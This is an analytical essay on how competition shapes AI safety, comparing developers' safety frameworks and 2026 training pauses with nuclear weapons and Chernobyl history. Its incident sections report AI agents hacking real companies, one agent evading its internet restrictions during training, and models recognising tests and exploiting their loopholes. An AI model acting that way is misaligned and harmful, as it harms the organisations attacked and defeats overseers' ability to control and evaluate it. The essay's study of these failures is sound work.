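Shared danger may be the most relevant of these cases to the United States and China, since each can fear a disaster without trusting the other. But it leads governments to slow down only if they recognise it. Real governments have to estimate the hazard, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly. If the true hazard is 1.2 and safety advances at half the full speed of capability, a well-informed leader would slow down. A leader that estimates the hazard at 0.3 would keep racing, and would reject an agreement to pace even if the other side were sure to keep it.

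## What AI developers did about safety under competition

Race models predict that competitors will cut precautions to stay ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar reasoning in their safety frameworks, where they tie some of their promises to what their rivals do. In these documents, developers explain how they will manage the risks of more capable AI models. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated these frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary. A company can therefore change its promises if keeping them would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

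### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level makes existing dangers much worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for example by breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

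The framework also covers what happens if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI reasons that the rival's model would raise the risk for everyone, so its own safeguards would achieve less. Before lowering them, the company would have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced the clause with the words "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

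The conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards in secret, but they still tie those safeguards to a careless rival's. If OpenAI blocked 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model and the rival blocked 40 per cent, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 41 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might stop OpenAI from lowering its rate long before it fell that far, but OpenAI decides for itself whether that risk has risen.

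Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

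The new policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model like Anthropic's | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Delay as needed to match or exceed their safety |
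| A competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies when several developers are closely matched and one of them is careless, even though a delay could be especially valuable then.

Another reason for the change, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company less honest when it assesses risk.

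People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a supporter who had pushed for the change from inside the company points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the piece objects that the old text read as an unconditional promise, so making it conditional was a "massive" change. The old promise was probably weaker than it sounded, but breaking it would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and the new policy removes much of that risk.

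Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The six-week training delay it announced in November seems to be an example, since Anthropic lacked the clear lead that would have required it to wait.

### Which rivals weaken the promises

Neither company distinguishes between American and foreign competitors in these clauses, but the gaps between developers suggest that American competitors matter more. The leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, whereas Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at up to six to 12 months in most cases, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic's only competitors were Chinese, its lead might well be long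 enough to trigger its promise to delay, so competition from OpenAI and Google is the main reason the promise does not bind it.

Rivalry between states has a clearer effect on security work. Some of that work is needed only because a hostile state might steal a model. Anthropic says in its policy that developers under a credible common safety regime would not have to protect their models from one another.

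International rivalry also makes it harder to replace voluntary promises with laws, since opponents of regulation can point to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues in response that good regulation often helps innovation. But much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so it may not apply to AI.

American companies have begun to cooperate on safety without a law requiring it. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working on a safety framework for several weeks (InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026)). He gave no details. Lawyers warned that courts could treat coordination between the companies as an illegal restriction of output. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller developer Cohere, suspects the leading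 companies could use safety standards to protect their position. Even if the project succeeds, it will reduce competitive pressure among these companies but will not directly change relations with China.

OpenAI also wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models cross an agreed level of capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company thinks common standards are needed to keep careful developers from falling behind. It proposes to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*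 (2026)). This matters because a common limit is of little use if developers can decide for themselves whether they have reached it.

### How long developers test their models

There is little reliable evidence on how competition has changed the time developers spend on safety testing. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. Nobody outside the company can check by how much, because there is no public record of when each test began and ended. A shorter review is not always worse, since automated tests can be faster than human testing.

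OpenAI confirms that faster releases changed its testing methods. It wrote in its 2025 framework that it could develop and release better models more often than ever, and therefore needed automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". It planned to check these tests with occasional deeper studies. Automation may have made up for the shorter schedule, but OpenAI would need to run the automated tests and the deeper studies on the same models to find out.

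Anthropic has published better evidence that rushing makes safety testing worse. Its original policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this schedule forced its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It finished one round three days late and concluded that the extra days had produced better results. Some tests still lacked basic techniques for measuring what a model can do, such as giving it several attempts and counting the best. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. Anthropic's own safety policy set these deadlines, so the case doesn't show that competition caused the haste.

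Even if developers keep testing periods the same length, the tests may now provide less protection. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Researchers may therefore need more time with each new model to reach the same confidence.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's pause followed a July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In early August, OpenAI also found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

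Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said people could not continue their work until it met that standard, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

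Meanwhile, OpenAI moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It strengthened its monitoring, added safeguards earlier in development and assigned more computing power to studying how its models reason. It also required its teams to train and test agents in isolated environments with limited internet access. The large training run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release, which began that week.

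This pause broadly followed a promise that did not depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, the company was rewriting the framework while Astra was paused. It had always planned to update the framework before reaching this level, but a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose a standard it can meet quickly.

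OpenAI stopped work again in September, this time on training and testing its most capable models, and used the pause for safety and security work. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links this pause to several security failures. In one, an agent got around its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. At the start of December, it was unclear whether the September pause had ended.

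Anthropic began its summer pause after reviewing 141,000 test runs and finding that Claude had hacked three organisations. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The rest of its work continued, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The later six-week delay affected pretraining, the first stage of training a new model. According to Amodei, no specific incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

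### Whether the pauses helped safety

During its August pause, OpenAI probably slowed capability work more than safety work, since it stopped some training and moved resources to safety. But the benefit was limited. If a company is a year from a capability threshold, stopping all capability work for two weeks gives its safety researchers only about 4 per cent more time, and OpenAI stopped only part of that work.

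The pauses also interrupted safety work. OpenAI's September pause covered tests of its most capable models, and Anthropic halted external evaluations of the abilities that had caused trouble. Safety researchers learn less about a model while they are not allowed to run it, though stopping these tests may have been sensible, because a test that lets an agent attack real companies is dangerous.

Anthropic's longer delay is also small compared with the recent increase in its pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six full weeks of a year would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

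These pauses show that leading developers can stop important work for weeks despite competition, though they might have stopped for longer without competitors. Rivalry did not cause the pauses, so they are not examples of rivalry giving developers more time for safety. OpenAI said in November that its September pause had set it back competitively, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already discussed coordinating a pause with rival developers, though they might have been hard to persuade. The companies' statements don't show how much of the competitive pressure came from China and how much from one another.

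### Whether haste caused the incidents

Other developers had similar accidents. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. In a test run by the security firm Irregular, a setup mistake gave Meta's Muse internet access, and it hacked another company.

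Four competitors had similar accidents within a few months, so one careless team is unlikely to explain them. The companies may all have hurried, or they may all have underestimated what their models could do. OpenAI's account supports the second explanation, since the company acknowledged that its models had quickly become better at hacking and that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough. Speed may still have been a cause, because assumptions become outdated sooner when capability advances faster.

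Some of the events were also rare enough for careful people to miss. If each of the three break-ins Anthropic found happened in a single test run, there was one for every 47,000 runs. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of finding any. Automated monitoring of every run could have found them sooner. An open internet connection is a simpler mistake that a check before the test would probably have revealed.

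Haste plausibly contributed to the accidents, but nobody has shown that it did. Investigators would need evidence that staff skipped a check to meet a deadline, or that hurried tests went wrong more often. The companies mention faulty setups and weak assumptions in their public explanations, but they have good reason not to disclose skipped checks. Connecting the accidents to rivalry with China is even harder, because all four companies also compete with one another.

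### What safety measures cost

If safety work is cheap, competition need not reduce it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety laws would cost developers too little to affect the race with China. The laws he considers require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, and he assumes that a large company would pay $25 million for similar work. If its next model costs at least $25 billion to train, testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

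Alexander then asked people who work at AI companies whether this was realistic. They told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total equal to about 1 per cent of training costs. He allows another 1 per cent for possible later rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. On these estimates, if the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

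This is a strong argument against the claim that modest safety laws would let China win. It is a weaker argument that competition does not affect safety work, because money is not developers' scarcest resource. An extra six weeks of testing may cost little, but it uses up half of a three-month lead over another American company. Experienced staff are also scarce. Anthropic had to take people from other teams when it expanded its safety work in the autumn. The company acknowledges in its policy that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

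Some safety measures also cost far more than 1 per cent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required. This shows that the cost can rise steeply as models become more dangerous, but it doesn't show that Alexander was wrong, because he was estimating the cost of laws then under discussion.

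If the 20 per cent applied to all of OpenAI's research, the same chips would do about 17 per cent less work. Research would slow by about 9 per cent if its speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's estimate implies. That would give safety researchers more time, but also give the company a reason to weaken its monitoring when a competitor came close. OpenAI was already short of computing power in September, when it stopped selling new $200 ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to keep enough capacity for existing customers.

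Smaller developers may find safety testing harder to afford. A $25 million testing programme is 0.1 per cent of a $25 billion training budget, but 5 per cent of a $500 million one. This matters for the independent Chinese companies, which have less money and fewer chips than the American leaders.

### Safety at Chinese developers

For years, Chinese developers published little about the safety of their models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Thorbecke does not identify the analysis, so it is hard to check which models it included. It also counts only published reports, and a company can test a model without publishing the results.

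She argues in the same column, from 1 December 2026, that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to neglect. She gives these recent examples:

| Company | Recent step |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests of severe risks |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned an outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
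| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its parameters in stages |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed |

Some of these steps reduce risk more directly than others. Moonshot gave up some capability, which matters especially for an open-weight model because users can remove many other safeguards. Zhipu's staged release let it stop if it found a problem, though it couldn't recall what it had already released. A report like Tencent's lets outsiders check a company's claims but doesn't itself make a model safer. Alibaba may have kept its stronger model closed partly to sell access to it.

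Independent tests of the models give more reason for concern. A Shanghai safety laboratory linked to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early forms of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. This does not show that Chinese models are less safe than American ones, whose agents have already broken into real companies. A fair comparison would need the same outsiders to test models from both countries with similar access.

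The Chinese government is also adding pressure. In September it published a new version of its AI safety framework that includes the risk of losing control of AI, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Thorbecke points out that a government so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate machines that act on their own. Chinese developers may therefore become more careful even if relations with Washington stay hostile. But they still have strong commercial reasons to release models quickly, and most of the steps Thorbecke lists are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last when a competitor moves ahead.

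## Safety in the nuclear arms race

AI developers have competed intensely for only a few years, which is too short to show whether safety eventually catches up with capability. Nuclear technology has existed for more than 80 years, and for over half of that time two hostile states raced to build better weapons. Its history can help show whether rivalry sped up a dangerous technology, how far safety fell behind, and whether haste, secrecy or indifference was to blame.

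### The race for the first bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared a German bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The US Army took charge of the American effort, the Manhattan Project, in 1942. The project spent about $2 billion and simultaneously tried several ways of producing bomb material, because nobody knew which would work. It tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after the first controlled chain reaction.

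Rivalry sped up the development of the atomic bomb, since a government at peace would hardly have spent so much on a device that might not work. The Americans feared that Germany would build one first, but in November 1944, investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered, because the United States was still fighting Japan and some American leaders were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

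In its hurry, the project took some avoidable risks. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, because a labour dispute had delayed the building intended for it outside the city. The team took precautions, such as stationing men above the reactor with a liquid that would stop the reaction, and nothing went wrong. But building it in the city saved only weeks and put many more people at risk.

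Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, lost two physicists in accidents with the same plutonium core. Plutonium can start a self-sustaining chain reaction if the material around it reflects enough escaping neutrons back into it. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking bricks around the core by hand and dropped one onto it. The radiation killed him within a month. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the core, with only a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing these experiments by hand, and researchers ran later ones by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

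The change required no new discovery, but it came nine months after Daghlian's accident. Habits from the war may have persisted, but it seems more important that people had got used to a danger they understood well. Wartime haste did not directly cause the delay, because Japan had announced its surrender six days before the first accident, and Slotin was showing a colleague how to do the experiment when the second happened.

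### How the Cold War removed a safety measure

To guard against accidents with early American nuclear bombs, crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, often in flight. If the aircraft crashed, the bomb's chemical explosive might go off, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) gives the example of a bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 with a bomb and its separate nuclear material on board.

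Inserting the capsule took time, and as fear of a surprise Soviet attack grew, the military wanted weapons that were always ready. The laboratories therefore designed sealed weapons, in which the nuclear material stays inside the explosive. Donnell notes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011) that sealed weapons were also more efficient and needed much less maintenance. The laboratories might have adopted them anyway, but rivalry made the change urgent, so they gave up the protection of a separate capsule before engineers had an equally good replacement.

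Between 1950 and 1980, 32 accidents involved American nuclear weapons. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. The Defense Department's public account said that one came down by parachute, the other broke apart on the ground, and neither exploded. It did not mention how close one of them had come to exploding. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) cites a laboratory report that had concluded that a bomb was "virtually" armed when it hit the ground. Crashes of bombers carrying nuclear weapons also spread radioactive material at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968.

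None of the 32 accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but this doesn't show that the weapons were safe. If each accident had carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, all 32 would still have had about a one-in-five chance of passing without one. The American design rule now allows a chance of one in a million per accident, and 32 accidents are far too few to distinguish that from 5 per cent.

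The count also leaves out some near misses. In 1962, crews at an overseas base found four bombs with their safety switches in the armed position, but the Defense Department did not classify the event as an accident. Stevens (2001) recounts in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that one of his engineers spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut that had connected two circuits inside the aircraft. Sandia designs the electrical and safety parts of American nuclear weapons, and Stevens later headed its nuclear safety department.

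### When the main safety devices arrived

Weapon designers wanted to be sure that a sealed weapon would cause no nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive went off at any single point, as might happen in a crash. They called this *one-point safety*. Los Alamos National Laboratory links the concern partly to how casually airmen handled the weapons, and describes a series of tests in the mid-to-late 1950s. This research began before sealed weapons were common, so in this case safety largely kept pace with weapon development.

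The next device was the *permissive action link*, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons based with NATO forces in Europe. The locks guard mainly against unauthorized use by thieves, allies or rogue officers, and do little to keep a weapon safe in a fire.

The accidents of the 1960s led to a more thorough redesign called *enhanced nuclear detonation safety*, which surrounds the parts needed for a nuclear explosion with a barrier against stray electricity. A switch called a stronglink opens the barrier only if it receives a specific pattern of signals, often 24 in a row, and locks if any signal is wrong. Other parts, called weaklinks, are designed to fail early. In a fuel fire, for example, a component needed to detonate the weapon melts before the barrier fails.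 The B61-5, built from 1977, was the first version of the B61 bomb with this protection, according to The War Zone's *Get to Know America's Long-Serving B61 Family of Nuclear Bombs*.

According to the same article, the B61-3 and B61-4 were the first to use an insensitive explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a fire or a fall. They entered service in 1979, according to Department of Defense records. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons, had published its first report on the explosive in 1975, and chemists had known about the compound since the 19th century.

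| Safety measure | Date | Years after the first bomb | Years after sealed weapons (about 1957) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | Tests from about 1955 | 10 | Slightly before |
| Electronic locks | Ordered in 1962 | 17 | 5 |
| Enhanced detonation safety | 1977 | 32 | 20 |
| Insensitive explosive | 1979 | 34 | 22 |

The last column is the better measure of the lag, because the early bombs did not need all of these devices. It still understates the problem, since a device protects only the weapons that contain it. In 1998 the oldest weapons in the American stockpile still had no modern stronglinks.

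### What caused the lag

Part of the cause was ignorance of how a weapon would behave in an accident. Donnell explains that early designers assumed, for instance, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit would make the weapon useless. Later tests showed that damaged wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably and could pass electricity to the parts that prepare a weapon to fire. A falling bomb also goes through much the same conditions whether the crew dropped it on purpose or the aircraft broke up, so switches that responded to those conditions could operate in either case.

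But the laboratories could have run such tests earlier. A military commission concluded in the late 1950s that sealed weapons needed more protection, and Donnell reports that only minor changes followed, mostly to prevent deliberate misuse. Stevens writes that designers did not fully appreciate the danger of accidents for about six more years. He blames this partly on the lack of a "conscience function", meaning laboratory staff whose job was to argue for safety.

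Governments adopted safety devices faster when the devices also gave them more control over their weapons. The locks came about five years after sealed weapons were introduced, while protection against fires and crashes took about 20. Kennedy had strong military and diplomatic reasons to keep weapons in Europe under American control, whereas protection against accidents mostly added cost and weight. Insensitive explosive, for example, releases less energy for its weight than the older, more sensitive kind. The Navy kept the older kind when it chose a warhead for its Trident II missile in the 1980s.

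Secrecy also slowed safety work inside the American programme. When Stevens took charge of weapon system safety at Sandia in 1961, he knew little about the locks, because colleagues kept that research from him to avoid upsetting the military. Seven years later, he had to go through a Pentagon agency's reports to learn how often accidents had happened. PBS's *The Accident Report* says that he and Bob Peurifoy, another Sandia engineer, were shocked by how vulnerable the weapons were. Some secrecy did make the weapons safer, though. Stevens himself worried that manuals with detailed circuit diagrams could help someone get past a weapon's protections.

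Haste explains the original danger better than it explains the long delay in fixing it. In the autumn of 1974, Sandia formally questioned the safety of bombs on aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off, and a review around the same time found four types of weapon that needed "time urgent" attention. The B28FI, one type of bomb found armed in 1962, stayed in the stockpile until the late 1980s. The *Annual Report to the President on Nuclear Weapons Surety for 1989*, by the Departments of Defense and Energy, lists it among the types retired for lacking modern safety features. A government acting in haste would have replaced the bomb in less than 27 years, so by then the main obstacle was that other military spending came first.

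### Safety work that the arms race paid for

The rivalry also led the United States to fund much of its safety work. The country kept designing new weapons to match Soviet ones, and Plummer and Greenwood describe a strong push to make each one safer than the last. Safety engineering slowed when the rivalry ended with the Cold War. The government cancelled every new weapon in full-scale development. After underground testing ended, the laboratories could not prove large design changes, and they dropped some promising ideas, including a paste explosive that would have been kept apart from the nuclear material until needed.

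The nuclear arms race provides evidence against the view that rivalry always makes countries neglect safety. Weapons laboratories fixed some faults before they caused an accident. In 1962, for example, Sandia found that radio waves might trigger a part in one type of naval bomb, and the government took the bombs out of use until engineers had replaced the part.

But much of this work dealt with dangers that rivalry had created. Keeping the nuclear material separate was cheap and very effective, but the United States abandoned the practice to be ready for a Soviet attack. In the formula's terms, rivalry raised both the rate of safety work and the amount needed. The end of the Cold War did the reverse. In September 1991 President Bush took American bombers off alert, which immediately made crashes with nuclear weapons on board much less likely, without requiring any new device. Retiring old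 weapons had a similar effect.

We cannot estimate *a* and *b* from the nuclear record, because nobody has built nuclear weapons without a rival in mind. The record suggests that counting safety inventions is a poor way to measure safety progress, because many were made during the Cold War, when most of the accidents also happened.

### Telling the Soviet Union about the locks

An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons to be secure. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the new locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Officials hoped that Soviet leaders would adopt the idea. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its own weapons, though it is hard to know how much the American disclosure influenced that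 decision.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied transfers like this in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He compared cases in which the United States succeeded or failed in cooperating on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports his finding that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

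Rivals can share a simple safety idea without much trust. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded lock was possible and useful, they could design their own without the Americans revealing how theirs worked. More complex protections are harder to share. To help a rival place a weaklink, for example, engineers would have to discuss how the rival's warhead is wired and how it behaves in a fire. Both sides would have to work together for a long time and risk exposing secrets.

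American and Russian weapon scientists did work together in this way in the 1990s, when relations were unusually good and both governments worried about poorly guarded warheads. Contact with China was more fragile. Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, describes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* how China, as a latecomer, was eager to learn about nuclear science, power and safety after the political opening of the early 1970s. American and Chinese weapon laboratories began to cooperate in the 1990s, but stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

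Civil cooperation lasted longer, and in 2016 the United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats, says that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement", though American and Chinese experts still met at the centre in July 2026. The breakdown in official engagement is a worrying precedent for cooperation on AI, because guarding nuclear material from terrorists benefits both countries and gives away little.

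RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the locks that contact between experts makes later cooperation easier, and that any help the United States gives on safety should not make Chinese AI more capable. RAND therefore prefers topics such as incident reporting and risk management to technical work. On Ding's account, a simple warning could also be worth sharing. For example, an American company could tell Chinese developers that its agents had broken out of a test through a faulty internet setting. The developers could then check their own settings without learning how the agents were trained.

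Restraint was much harder to agree on. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American monopoly. Chinese state media criticised Amodei's call for pacing on similar grounds.

### The Soviet reactor with a hidden fault

The Soviet RBMK power reactor descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and the secretive ministry in charge of nuclear weapons also oversaw it. Reusing military technology let the Soviet Union build large power stations quickly, without the huge steel pressure vessels that its factories struggled to produce. The arms race therefore indirectly helped the country build the RBMK sooner, though it built the reactor because it needed electricity.

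The design had two faults that became dangerous together. First, steam could increase the reactor's power. Water cooled the RBMK and absorbed some neutrons, so when water boiled away, more neutrons were left to split atoms, which produced more heat and more steam. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, the design documents wrongly stated that steam would reduce power in normal operation.

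The second fault was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to slow the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor with water beneath it. As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor. Since graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there briefly sped up. A full emergency shutdown took 18 seconds, so if many rods were raised, starting one could increase the reactor's power before reducing it.

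Operators had the first of two early warnings in November 1975, about a year after the first RBMK began commercial operation near Leningrad, when power rose out of control in part of the reactor and destroyed a fuel channel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a new rule then required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the reactor, and to get the chief engineer's permission to continue with fewer than 26. But staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread. Their documents contained no warning that with too few rods inserted, the emergency system could increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it.

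The second warning came in 1983, when engineers testing a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania saw the control rods briefly increase the reaction. The chief designer told other plants that he would restrict how many rods operators could raise fully, but the restriction never came. The designers apparently thought the dangerous conditions would not occur in practice.

They occurred at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps, and they had raised so many rods that the reserve was well below 15. They could not easily see this, because the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the reserve and its display was about 50 metres from the control desk. At 1.23 am an operator pressed the emergency button. Alarms signalled a power surge three seconds later, and the reactor exploded. Experts still disagree about whether boiling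 water or the descending rods started the surge, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*.

### Why nobody fixed it in time

Before Chernobyl, engineers had a little over ten years after the Leningrad accident to correct the design, and about two and a half after the tests at Ignalina. Soviet plants modified their control rods soon after the disaster, so the fix was not especially hard. Haste can explain why the first reactors had these faults, but not why the faults remained a decade later.

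Secrecy is a better explanation. The IAEA's advisers found that designers, builders, operators and regulators communicated poorly and did not pass on what they learned from running the reactors. Secrecy also delayed an honest account of the accident. In August 1986 Soviet scientists told experts in Vienna that operators had broken the rules, and the advisers found this plausible. They revised their view in 1992, after two Soviet committees had described the reactor's design faults.

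Yet better access to foreign knowledge would not have been enough. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American operators studied mishaps more systematically and improved their training. The IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on these lessons. The lessons were public, so indifference must have been part of the reason. Rivalry with the West may have strengthened this indifference, because admitting a fault would have embarrassed the Soviet state. But a government that punishes bad news can hide accidents even without a foreign rival.

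The Chernobyl disaster brought the two sides together. In September 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to quickly report any nuclear accident that could affect their neighbours. In May 1989, three years after the disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members inspect one another's plants and share reports of mishaps in confidence. Relations had improved by then, so this cooperation did not happen at the height of the rivalry.

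### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear cases resemble AI most closely in how knowledge of danger failed to reach the people who needed it. RBMK operators did not know about the danger from the control rods, although the designers did. AI developers learn about failures in private tests, and no rule requires them to tell a foreign competitor that may run a similar system months later. Even an early instruction can fail if it comes without a reason, as the rule about 15 rods did. A Chinese developer that receives a list of recommended safeguards without the reasons for them may drop the most important one.

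In both fields, people trusted protections they had never tested under realistic conditions. Weapon designers expected melted solder to make a bomb harmless, and in 2026 OpenAI admitted that its safety assumptions had not kept up with its models' hacking skills. As with the locks on nuclear weapons, governments may also quickly fund measures that stop rivals from stealing AI models while neglecting accidents in their own laboratories.

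AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make late safety fixes less useful and testing less reliable. American bombs stayed in service for decades, so engineers could protect or retire old ones even when a fix took 20 years. AI developers release new models every few months, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. A safety method that arrives two years late may therefore protect against systems that are no longer the most dangerous. Some AI models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which nuclear weapons do not do.

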